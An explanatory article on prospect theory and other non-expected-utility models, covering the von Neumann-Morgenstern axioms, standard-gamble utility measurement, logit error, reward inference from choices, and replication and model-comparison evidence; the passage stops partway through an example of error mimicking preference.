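# Prospect theory and other non-expected-utility models in inferring preferences from choices

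## Reading a utility function off choices

Prospect theory is a model of how people choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 as an alternative to expected utility, the standard model of such choices in economics. It belongs to a family of non-expected-utility models, each of which drops some part of the standard model to fit how people actually choose.

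The choice of model matters most when someone infers what people value from what they choose. Health services do this when they ask patients about hypothetical treatments and use the answers to set priorities. Engineers do it when they build machines that must learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Both assume a rule that turns values into choices, then use it to work out the values from the choices they observe. The usual rule is expected utility, often with some random error added. If the rule is wrong, the inferred values will be wrong too, and the data may show no sign of the problem.

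### Lotteries and the axioms

A lottery, in this literature, is any option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. A coin toss for $100 is a lottery, and so is an operation with a 95% chance of success. A sure outcome counts as a lottery too, with a single probability of 1. Someone who follows expected utility attaches a number, the utility u, to every outcome, multiplies each utility by the probability of its outcome, and adds up:

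EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The person then prefers whichever lottery has the higher total.

It is not obvious why anyone's preferences should have this form. A person could, for example, give most weight to the worst outcome instead of multiplying and adding. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944. They started from preferences between lotteries, without assuming utilities, and worked out which preferences look as if the person had done the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their result with four axioms. The first, completeness, means that the person can compare any two lotteries, even if they find them equally good. The second, transitivity, means that someone who likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, also likes C at least as much as A. The third,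 continuity, means that if B lies between A and C in the person's preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Continuity can sound absurd when A is death and C is a gain of $10, since most people would refuse that gamble at any odds. But the encyclopedia points out that the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

The fourth axiom, independence, carries most of the weight. Take any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p greater than 0. Then:

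A is at least as good as B if and only if a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as a gamble that gives B with probability p and C otherwise.

Both mixtures lead to C with the same probability, so C should drop out of the comparison, because the outcomes of a lottery exclude one another. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but no one receives two prizes from the same lottery, so one prize can't make another more valuable. People nonetheless violate the independence axiom in regular ways, and prospect theory was developed in large part to explain those violations.

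Von Neumann and Morgenstern never wrote down the independence axiom. In *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Fishburn and Wakker (1995) traced the omission to the 1944 proof, which mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries rather than single lotteries. This makes sense only if swapping a lottery for an equally good one leaves the value of the mixture unchanged, which is already a version of independence. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the condition in 1950, in the same issue of one journal, but its absence from the original proof continued to cause confusion until Edmond Malinvaud explained it in 1952.

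According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique up to scale and origin, meaning that any other function that represents the same preferences in this way equals a·u + b, for some positive number a and some number b. The Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales are related in the same way. An analyst can therefore say that one improvement matters three times as much to a person as another, but not how good an outcome is in absolute terms or whether it matters more to one person than to another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two people might have identical preferences even though one considers a holiday a dream come true and the other considers it the best of a bad lot.

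The theorem also gives no reason to think that people carry these numbers in their heads. Many economists define a preference as just a disposition to choose. Completeness then follows automatically, because a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers define a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. The disagreement matters because a choice can fail to reflect the underlying preference only on the philosophers' definition.

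### Measuring utility, step by step

Because the scale and origin of a utility function are arbitrary, an analyst can choose the values of two outcomes and measure the others against them. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam (the cities are the encyclopedia's). The analyst sets u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0, then offers a choice between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with probability p of Cardiff and 1 − p of Amsterdam. The traveller takes the lottery at p = 0.95 and Bangkok at p = 0.5. At some probability in between, say p = 0.75, the traveller is indifferent. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so u(Bangkok) = 0.75. If the analyst had set u(Amsterdam) = 1 and u(Cardiff) = 5 instead, u(Bangkok) would be 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's value to Cardiff's.

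Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, calls this p the probability equivalent of the sure outcome. Health researchers still use the procedure, which they call the standard gamble. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, which concerns patients with glioma, a brain tumour, describes the conventional question as a choice between a health state for certain and a gamble between perfect health and immediate death. Few people can name their point of indifference directly, so interviewers narrow it down through a series of choices. For each of seven intermediate results of breast reconstruction, the interviewer in *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* began with a 100% chance of the best result and lowered it until the patient preferred the intermediate result for certain. A patient who accepts the gamble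 at 80% and refuses it at 75% has revealed only that the utility of the sure outcome lies between 0.75 and 0.8.

One can also work in reverse, holding the lottery fixed and finding the sure amount that the person considers exactly as good, called the lottery's certainty equivalent. If the person follows expected utility, both methods give the same utility function, but Sugden notes that in practice the results often disagree.

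In this model, risk aversion comes from the curvature of the utility function, as certainty equivalents show. A person with u(x) = √(x/100) for sums between $0 and $100 has u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. A coin toss between $100 and nothing therefore has an expected utility of 0.5, and its certainty equivalent is $25, because √0.25 = 0.5. This person would swap a lottery worth $50 on average for any sure amount above $25, because the first $25 adds as much utility as the remaining $75. If u is a straight line, the certainty equivalent is $50 and the person is indifferent to risk. If u curves upwards, as in u(x) = (x/100)², the certainty equivalent is about $71 and the person is risk-seeking.

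Expected utility theory represents a person's attitude to risk only through the curvature of u, which also describes how the value of an extra dollar changes as the person gets richer. The model therefore has to represent someone who hates gambling as someone who values each additional dollar less than the last. Prospect theory and related models add other ways to represent attitudes to risk, including a separate weight for losses and a distorted scale of probability.

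### Random error and the logit rule

Real choices are messier than the theorem allows. The same person, asked the same question twice, may answer differently, and a single inconsistent answer would refute any exact utility function. Researchers therefore add an error term, most often in the form of the logit choice rule. For a lottery L against a sure amount S:

P(person chooses L) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(EU(L) − u(S))))

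The parameter β measures how closely choices follow expected utility. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1. With more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility).

The logit rule follows from assuming that a random disturbance shifts the person's valuation of each option just before they choose, and that they take whichever option then looks best. *High-Dimensional Linear Preference Model* uses the known result that if the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly the logit ones. A normal distribution would be just as believable, but it doesn't give such a short formula.

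A question in *Can differences in individual learning explain patterns of technology adoption*, a study of rice farming in Bihar, India, offers a choice between a sure 20 rupees and a lottery. The lottery pays 40 rupees if someone draws a blue bead and 10 if the bead is green. Suppose, for illustration, that a participant thinks the colours equally likely and has u(x) = √x. The lottery's expected utility is 0.5 × 6.32 + 0.5 × 3.16 = 4.74, the utility of the sure payment is 4.47, and the difference is 0.27. With β = 5, the participant chooses the lottery with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.36)), or about 80%. With β = 1, the probability is 57%. Both results depend on the assumption that the participant thinks the colours equally likely. When nobody announces the probabilities, an analyst has to infer or assume the person's beliefs as well as their values.

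*Risk preferences impose a hidden distortion on measures of choice impulsivity* fits such a model to each participant, with one parameter for the curvature of utility and another, β, for the randomness of choice. Changing the curvature shifts the person's indifference point, while β determines how sharply choices switch on either side of it.

People's error rate can also show how close two options are in value, if they err more often when the options are closer. *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys* uses this idea. The experimenters had monkeys choose between two certain amounts of juice that differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 millilitres, at different points on a range from 0.05 to 0.5 millilitres. Where the monkeys picked the larger amount less reliably, the experimenters inferred that the utility curve was flatter. This method gives a utility function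 without using lotteries, provided one trusts the model of error. Whether that function matches the one inferred from lotteries is an empirical question.

### The same problem with a reward function

Machine learning adopted this method under different names. A reward function is a numerical score of outcomes or actions, and inverse reinforcement learning is the task of estimating it from observed behaviour. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) formulate inverse reinforcement learning as a case of preference elicitation and list expected utility among the main assumptions.

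Choices can also come in sequences. An agent (a person, an animal or a program) moves through a series of situations, takes an action in each, and collects rewards that the observer cannot see. Its utility is the sum of those rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assume that the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), which is the logit rule with Q in place of expected utility. The observer starts with a range of candidate reward functions, calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each, and shifts belief towards the candidates that make them probable. Summing the rewards is also a modelling choice. As an alternative, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis mention an agent collecting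 gold coins in a maze with traps, whose utility is the logarithm of the number of coins it gets out with. That agent is risk-averse about coins, and an observer who assumed its utility was simply the number of coins would misread its caution.

Learning from pairwise comparisons is simpler still. People look at two items, for instance two answers from a language model, and pick the better one. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that they pick A over B with probability

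exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the reward function. Divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)) and the logit rule for two options reappears, with β set to 1. If people prefer A in 80% of comparisons, r(A) must exceed r(B) by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. As with the monkeys, the size of the difference comes entirely from how often people disagree or waver. A system that later uses r to weigh risky actions by their expected reward treats those numbers as if they were von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, though no one has offered the people a lottery.

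### What the inferred preference is for

How the analyst should use the result depends on the purpose. An analyst who wants to predict the participant who chooses the bead lottery 80% of the time should forecast the lottery with 80% confidence. Participants in *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others* had a similar task. They learned about a partner's taste for risk from feedback over 20 trials and went on predicting the partner's choices in 10 more. A machine built to imitate the person who favors the bead lottery should choose it about 80% of the time and the sure payment otherwise, including the person's mistakes. But a machine that acts on the person's behalf should choose the lottery every time, if the model is right.

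A model that predicts or imitates people's choices only has to reproduce the pattern, whatever its cause, but acting for someone also requires deciding which parts of the pattern express that person's values. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report that policies computed from their inferred rewards outperformed the observed agent by the agent's own preferences. This is possible only because they treat any behavior the reward function doesn't explain as a failure to satisfy those preferences. That seems harmless for random slips, but it is much less clear how to treat regular departures from expected utility that the same person repeats across choices.

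There are three competing views of those departures. The first is that people have expected-utility preferences but make random errors, and that a good enough model of the errors will explain most of the apparent departures. The second is that people have expected-utility preferences but systematic biases distort their choices, so an analyst should estimate and remove the biases before acting on anyone's behalf. The third is that the departures are genuine preferences about risk itself, so an analyst who corrects them would be overruling what people want.

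## How prospect theory departs from expected utility

The best-known evidence that people depart systematically from expected utility comes from pairs of simple questions. Any single answer is reasonable, but the combination of answers can conflict with the theory. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) put such questions to students and university staff, most of them in Israel. The sums were hypothetical and in Israeli pounds, when a typical family there lived on about 3,000 pounds a month. The table shows three of the pairs and the share of respondents who chose each option.

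| Pair | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Common consequence, with a sure amount | 2,400 for sure (82%) | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing (18%) |
| Common consequence, without a sure amount | 34% chance of 2,400 (17%) | 33% chance of 2,500 (83%) |
| Common ratio, with a sure amount | 3,000 for sure (80%) | 80% chance of 4,000 (20%) |
| Common ratio, without a sure amount | 25% chance of 3,000 (35%) | 20% chance of 4,000 (65%) |
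| Losses, with a sure amount | Lose 3,000 for sure (8%) | 80% chance of losing 4,000 (92%) |
| Losses, without a sure amount | 25% chance of losing 3,000 (58%) | 20% chance of losing 4,000 (42%) |

### What the choices rule out

The common-consequence pair adapts a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. One option in the first choice is a sure 2,400. Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options produces the second choice, between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. Because both options lose the same thing, the independence axiom implies that the preference between them should not change. Yet 61% of respondents took the sure 2,400 in the first choice and the 33% chance of 2,500 in the second.

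Professionals do this too, even when nobody tells them the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a version in which the payoffs depended on the difference between that day's closing value of the Dow Jones index and the next day's. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $75,000 if the difference exceeded 35 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $25,000 if it was below 30. Here 68% took the sure $25,000. When both options paid nothing for a difference below 30, 77% chose the option that could pay $75,000. In all, 53% of the managers made both of these choices, which together violate independence.

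In the common-ratio pair, dividing both chances of winning by four turns 100% and 80% into 25% and 20%. A few lines of algebra show that no utility function fits the majority's answers. Set u(0) = 0, which is allowed because the origin of the scale is arbitrary. Then:

- Choosing 3,000 for sure means that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).
- Choosing the 20% chance of 4,000 means that 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000).
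- Multiplying the second line by 4 gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first.

The two choices conflict with expected utility whatever the shape of u. Since the shares of respondents who made each choice, 80% and 65%, add up to 145%, at least 45% must have made both. An analyst who wants to keep expected utility has to attribute their answers to random error.

When Kahneman and Tversky changed the gains to losses, preferences reversed, a pattern known as the reflection effect. Almost everyone preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. This counts against the most obvious explanation of the other results, that people simply like certainty or dislike variability, because such people would accept the sure loss. Certainty seems to increase both the appeal of gains and the aversion to losses.

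### The reference point and the value function

Economists usually apply expected utility to a person's final wealth. Another pair of questions from 1979 suggests that people don't think this way. One group imagined receiving 1,000 in addition to what they owned, and then chose between 500 more for sure and an even chance of 1,000 more. A second group imagined receiving 2,000, and then chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups faced the same choice in terms of final wealth, between adding 1,500 for sure and an even chance of adding 1,000 or 2,000. But 84% of the first group took the sure amount, while 69% of the second group gambled. The respondents seem to have ignored the initial bonus, which was the same for both options in each question, and considered only the gains or losses that followed.

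Prospect theory assigns value to gains and losses relative to a reference point, which is usually what the person has now but can also be what they expected to have. The theory has no formula for finding this point. Tversky and Kahneman describe a framing phase, in which the person works out what the options are and what would count as a gain or a loss, but they concede that no formal theory of framing exists. An analyst who infers values from choices must therefore determine the reference point some other way, and may get it wrong.

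The value function v replaces the utility function. It equals zero at the reference point and flattens out in both directions, so that the step from a gain of $100 to a gain of $200 matters more than the step from $1,100 to $1,200, and likewise for losses. Kahneman and Tversky call this diminishing sensitivity. It makes v concave for gains, which favours caution, and convex for losses, which favours gambling. Tversky and Kahneman used this formula in 1992:

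v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ × (−x)^β for losses

The exponents α and β set the curvature of the value function for gains and losses, respectively. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion. When α and β are equal, a loss counts λ times as much as a gain of the same size. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 about −129.

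Loss aversion shows up most clearly in coin tosses that mix a gain with a loss. The median participant in the 1992 experiment would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if the other side paid at least $202. For a possible loss of $25, the prize had to be at least $61.

Another comparison from the same experiment shows that a smoothly curved utility function can't easily explain such caution. Tversky and Kahneman described a coin toss between losing $20 and winning $50, then asked participants what prize would make up for a loss of $50 instead of $20. The median answer was $112, so participants wanted $62 of extra prize for $30 of extra loss. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to the three fixed amounts, which turned every outcome into a gain. Participants now wanted only $29 of extra prize for the same $30 reduction in the other outcome. To produce this result, a utility function for wealth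 would need a sharp bend at the person's current wealth, and the bend would have to move whenever they got richer or poorer.

### The probability weighting function

In expected utility, a 10% chance of a prize contributes exactly a tenth of the prize's utility. Prospect theory replaces the probability p with w(p), where w is the probability weighting function. It leaves impossibility at 0 and certainty at 1, but raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and high ones. The 1992 version has this formula for gains:

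w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 the formula reduces to w(p) = p, and smaller values of γ bend the curve more. With the 1992 estimate for gains, γ = 0.61, probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have weights of about 0.19, 0.42 and 0.71. The curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between, which Tversky and Kahneman see as another case of diminishing sensitivity. Impossibility and certainty are natural reference points, and a change in probability matters less the further it is from either of them. For example, going from a 90% to a 100% chance of winning feels like a bigger change than going from 60% to 70%.

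In prospect theory, a decision weight is how much an outcome counts in a choice, which can differ from how likely the person believes the outcome is. Someone can know that a lottery pays out one time in ten and still give the prize a weight of nearly one fifth when choosing, so teaching people the correct odds may not change their choices.

The steepness near certainty explains the common-consequence pair. Reducing a probability from 1 to 0.99 lowers its weight by about 0.09, while reducing it from 0.34 to 0.33 lowers its weight by only about 0.005. When a sure 2,400 is available, the 1% chance of getting nothing looks like a serious drawback. When neither option is certain, the same percentage point hardly matters, and people choose the option that offers an extra 100 pounds.

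The common-ratio pair works in a similar way. On the 1992 estimates, 4,000 has 1.29 times the value of 3,000, and a probability of 0.8 has a weight of 0.61. Multiplying these makes the gamble worth about 0.78 times as much as the sure 3,000, so the person takes the sure amount. Dividing both probabilities by four gives 0.2 and 0.25, which have weights of 0.26 and 0.29. The ratio of the weights rises from 0.61 to 0.90, so the chance of 4,000 is now worth about 1.16 times as much as the chance of 3,000, and the person switches.

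### Dominated options and the cumulative version

The basic formula of the 1979 theory multiplies each outcome's value by the weight of its own probability and adds the results. It can therefore predict that a person will prefer an option that is worse in every respect. This fault bothered economists more than any of the theory's psychology.

Nobody should prefer a lottery that gives a 10% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $90 to a simple 20% chance of $100, since the lottery offers the same overall chance of winning and sometimes pays less. The 20% chance of $100 stochastically dominates the lottery, meaning that for any sum, it offers at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, and for some sums a better one. But w(0.2) is only 0.261, while w(0.1) is 0.186, so the formula gives the 20% chance a value of 0.261 × 57.5 = 15.0 and the inferior lottery a value of 0.186 × 57.5 +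 0.186 × 52.5, or about 20.5. The lottery scores higher because the formula overweights a small probability twice when one prize is split into two slightly different ones.

To keep their formula from predicting that people choose dominated options, Kahneman and Tversky originally proposed that people edit their options before valuing them and throw out any that another option plainly beats. Critics found this unsatisfying. The 1979 formula was also hard to extend to lotteries with many outcomes, where the sum of the weights could be far from 1.

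The cumulative version removes both problems by changing what the weighting function applies to. Instead of the probability of getting exactly $90, it uses the probability of getting $90 or more. The economist John Quiggin had proposed this for decisions under risk in 1982, in what became known as rank-dependent utility, which some economists also defend as a theory of what people genuinely prefer. Tversky and Kahneman applied the idea to gains and losses separately. The value of a lottery is then

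V = π₁v(x₁) + π₂v(x₂) + … + πₙv(xₙ)

where the decision weight π of each outcome is a difference between two values of the weighting function:

- for a gain x, π = w⁺(chance of x or better) − w⁺(chance of better than x)
- for a loss x, π = w⁻(chance of x or worse) − w⁻(chance of worse than x)

Here w⁺ is the weighting function for gains given above. The function for losses, w⁻, has the same form, with δ in place of γ.

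For a lottery with a 10% chance of $100, a 40% chance of $50, and a 50% chance of nothing, the calculation starts from the best outcome and works down.

- The weight of $100 is w⁺(0.1) = 0.19.
- The chance of $50 or better is 0.5, so the weight of $50 is w⁺(0.5) − w⁺(0.1) = 0.42 − 0.19 = 0.23.
- The weight of nothing is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58, though this makes no difference, because v(0) = 0.

The lottery's value is 0.19 × 57.5 + 0.23 × 31.3, or about 18. That equals the value of a sure $27, which is less than the lottery's average payout of $30. Although $50 is four times as likely as $100, it gets only slightly more weight, because its weight comes from the flat middle of the weighting curve.

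The weight of a given probability therefore depends on how its outcome ranks among the possible outcomes. A 10% chance of the best outcome has a weight of 0.19. A 10% chance of a middling outcome has a weight of only 0.05, as with $50 in a lottery that offers a 40% chance of $100, a 10% chance of $50 and a 50% chance of nothing. If a lottery instead pays $100 with a 90% chance and $50 otherwise, $50 is the worst outcome and its 10% chance has a weight of 0.29. Extreme outcomes, whether good or bad, get more weight than their probability.

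This removes the violation of dominance. In the lottery with prizes of $100 and $90, the weight of $100 is 0.19 and the weight of $90 is 0.26 − 0.19 = 0.07. Together they come to 0.26, which is w⁺(0.2), the weight of the plain 20% chance of $100. Splitting a prize no longer creates extra weight, so lowering one of the parts can only lower the lottery's value. But people do sometimes choose dominated lotteries when the description hides the dominance, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that the cumulative version can't explain those choices.

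For a lottery with both gains and losses, the weights of the losses are calculated from the worst outcome upward. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a game in which a player rolls a die once, receives the number shown in dollars if it is even, and pays it if it is odd. The weight of winning $6 is w⁺(1/6), that of winning $4 is w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), and that of winning $2 is w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3). The losses of $5, $3 and $1 are weighted the same way, using w⁻. On the 1992 estimates, the gains contribute 1.6 to the value of the game and the losses −3.1, so the player declines the game even though it pays 50 cents a round on average.

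### The 1992 experiment

These estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford who had no special training in decision theory. Tversky and Kahneman paid them $25 each for three one-hour sessions, regardless of their choices. A computer displayed a lottery, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, together with seven sure amounts. The student chose between the lottery and each sure amount, then did the same with seven more closely spaced amounts around the point where their answers switched. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest sure amount accepted and the highest refused as the lottery's certainty equivalent. The students evaluated 56 two-outcome lotteries this way, half with gains and half with losses, and also completed a few problems that mixed the two.

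Tversky and Kahneman then fitted the formula to each student separately. The median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents, α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ.

With these numbers, a 10% chance of $100 has a value of 0.19 × 57.5, or about 10.7, which is the same value as a sure $15 or so. The weighting function nearly doubles the influence of the prize, but the curvature of v offsets part of this increase. A 90% chance of $100 has a weight of 0.71 and is worth about $68. The same person would therefore pay more than the average payout of $10 for the first lottery, but much less than the average payout of $90 for the second.

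The pattern reverses for losses. A 10% chance of losing $100 is as bad as a sure loss of about $13, and a 90% chance is as bad as a sure loss of about $75. The person would pay more than the expected $10 loss to get rid of the small risk, but would rather take the 90% gamble than accept a sure loss of $80. Tversky and Kahneman call this combination the fourfold pattern, and they suggest that the overweighting of small probabilities helps explain why both lottery tickets and insurance are popular. For four lotteries, the next table shows the average payout, the certainty equivalent implied by the median estimates, and the certainty equivalent that the median student gave.

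| Lottery | Average payout | Implied by the estimates | Median student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 |

The pattern held for individuals as well as for medians. When the probability was at least 50%, all 25 students mostly avoided risk with gains and mostly sought it with losses, and 22 showed the full fourfold pattern. But students who were more cautious with gains tended to be slightly less cautious with losses. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion. Measuring how someone gambles with gains therefore gives little idea of how they will gamble with losses.

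An analyst who assumed expected utility could easily miss all this. Setting u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, the analyst would read the certainty equivalents of $15 and $68 as u($15) = 0.1 and u($68) = 0.9. These values fit a possible utility function, convex for small sums and concave for large ones. The problem appears only when the prize changes. If the same person faced lotteries for $1,000, the certainty equivalents would be about $150 and $680, and the utility function would seem to switch from convex to concave at a larger sum than before.

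The median estimates also describe a typical person imperfectly. They imply that someone would need a prize of about $274 to risk $100 on a coin toss, but the median student asked for $202. Each parameter's median is taken separately, so the combination may not match any one participant. The fit also varies with the size of the prize. The median student valued a 10% chance of $50 at $9, more than the average payout of $5, but valued a 10% chance of $200 at $20, which is exactly the average payout and so shows no risk-seeking.

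People can overvalue small chances of winning even when a lot of real money is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata with master's students in Beijing, who could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. The students priced a 5% chance of winning at three times its average payout. But they showed little of the usual caution about likely gains. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to Kachelmeier and Shehata's use of selling prices, which tend to be higher than certainty equivalents derived from choices.

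The exact shape of the weighting function is less certain than its general form. Tversky and Kahneman considered their formula a good approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. Closer to the ends, people may greatly overweight a tiny probability or ignore it altogether. The main alternative comes from the economist Drazen Prelec, who derived it in 1998 from assumptions about preferences:

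w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

This α is separate from the exponent of the value function. For any α between 0 and 1, Prelec's curve has the same inverted S-shape and crosses the line w(p) = p at about 0.37. It always rises with p, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's formula falls over part of its range if γ is below about 0.28. The two curves are close for ordinary probabilities. At α = 0.65, Prelec's curve gives a weight of 0.18 to a probability of 0.1 and 0.79 to a probability of 0.9.

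### How well the patterns have held up

Many famous results in psychology have failed to replicate in larger studies. To test the 1979 results, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They changed only the sums of money, to suit current local incomes.

With all countries pooled, 94% of the questions gave the original result. The exception was the choice between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000. Respondents split almost evenly on it, whereas 65% had preferred the larger prize in 1979. In every country, many more people took the riskier option in this question than when the alternative was a sure 3,000, so the common-ratio effect still appeared. But the majority preference no longer reversed between the two questions, which matters for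 anyone who wants to explain the effect by random error.

Most effects were smaller than in 1979. The reflection effect was the least reliable, replicating in 73% of the comparisons that tested it, while the other effects replicated in all 19 countries.

Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory could account for 91% of the paired answers and expected utility for only 44%. This comparison favors prospect theory partly because the theory allows more combinations of answers. In the common-ratio pair, for instance, expected utility allows two of the four possible combinations and prospect theory allows three, so people who answered by tossing a coin would conform to prospect theory 75% of the time. The direction of the departures from expected utility is better evidence for prospect theory. About 47% of the paired answers departed in the way the theory predicts, and only 9% in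 the opposite way.

Researchers have measured loss aversion far more since 1992, and the original estimate of 2.25 now looks somewhat high. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. A few study characteristics were associated with higher or lower estimates, but most made little difference.

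The estimates behind this average vary widely. An earlier version of the same work, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), reports that the median estimate was only 1.69 and that some very high values pulled up the mean. About 94% of the estimates were above 1, the point at which losses and gains count equally. The paper also describes a smaller meta-analysis by Lukasz Walasek and colleagues, who refitted a single model to the raw data of 17 articles and found an average of 1.31.

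Part of the spread in estimates of λ may come from how studies define it. If the exponents for gains and losses differ, the ratio of a loss's value to that of an equal gain depends on the amount, and λ is that ratio for one unit of money. Switching from dollars to cents would then change λ without changing anyone's choices. Estimates are fully comparable only across studies that define λ in the same way.

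The choice of participants may matter even more. About half of the studies that Brown and colleagues collected used university populations. Representative U.S. surveys of 3,000 people in total have since found that about half of the population is loss tolerant, meaning that they accept gambles that lose money on average. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may explain why experiments with students find so much of it. An analyst who assumes that λ is about 2 for everyone will misread the choices of a large part of the public.

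## The view that expected utility plus random error is enough

An economist can accept these results and still doubt that they require a new theory. Any model of real choices needs an error term. If the errors are large enough and of the right kind, they may produce much of the behavior that prospect theory explains with nonlinear probability weighting.

The main attraction of this view is its simplicity. A power utility function with logit error has two parameters for each person, the exponent and β. The 1992 version of prospect theory has five, not counting the error term, and the analyst must also guess the reference point. Every extra parameter makes it easier for a model to fit noise in the data. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, put the number of rival theories well into double figures and credited expected utility's success as a modeling tool to its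 simplicity.

Expected utility also gives the analyst a way to identify mistakes. If someone chooses the safer option in the first common-ratio question and the riskier one in the second, expected utility implies that at least one answer is a mistake. Prospect theory allows this combination, so an analyst who adopts it loses one way of separating people's preferences from their careless mistakes.

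### The model comparisons of 1994

In November 1994, *Econometrica* published two consecutive papers on whether the newer theories fit well enough to justify their complexity. In one of them, *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked participants 100 questions, each a choice between two options, and repeated the same questions on another occasion. Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, report that there were 80 participants. Hey and Orme fitted 11 models to each participant separately because they assumed that everyone was different.

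A more general model always fits at least as well as the model it generalizes, so a fair comparison has to penalize extra parameters. Hey and Orme did this partly with likelihood-ratio tests. At the usual 5% level, a model with one extra parameter passes if it raises the logarithm of the probability of the person's answers by about 1.9. With 200 answers, that means making each answer about 1% more probable on average. Even so, Hey and Orme concluded that for many participants, several of the generalizations did not fit significantly better than expected utility. This doesn't show that expected utility is correct, and a newer theory may have described other participants better. But it does mean that an analyst who fitted plain expected utility to many of these people would have lost little.

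Few studies collect 200 answers from each person. The other 1994 paper, *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (Camerer and Harless, 1994), pooled 23 existing data sets with several thousand choices. Earlier tests had mostly counted the answers that agreed with each theory and ignored any pattern in the rest. Camerer and Harless estimated how probable each theory made all the answers, including the inconsistent ones. Four theories offered the best trade-offs between fit and simplicity: expected utility, the even simpler rule of maximizing the average payout, prospect theory, and mixed fanning, in which people's caution first increases and then decreases as the lotteries on offer get better.

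The ranking depended heavily on the questions. Expected utility did poorly when the two lotteries in a pair had different possible outcomes, and better when they had the same ones. This is a problem for measuring utilities, because the standard gamble and the certainty equivalent both compare a sure outcome with a gamble, which never have the same possible outcomes.

### How error can look like a preference

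No theory of behavior will be right every time, and Starmer suggests that we can ask at most that departures be equally likely in each direction. Suppose that everyone facing a common-ratio pair follows expected utility and slips with the same probability in each question. Someone who prefers the safer option in both questions is then as likely to slip in the first as in the second, so the two inconsistent combinations of answers should be equally common. A constant error rate therefore can't explain the results of the replication by Ruggeri and colleagues, which covered several kinds of pairs and found that departures in the direction prospect theory predicts were about five times as common as the opposite kind.

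The logit rule makes errors more frequent when the options are closer in value, which changes the result. Take someone with u(0) = 0, u(3,000) = 0.85 and u(4,000) = 1:

- The sure 3,000 has an expected utility of 0.85 and the 80% chance of 4,000 has 0.80, a gap of 0.05.
- The 25% chance of 3,000 has an expected utility of 0.2125 and the 20% chance of 4,000 has 0.20, a gap of 0.0125.

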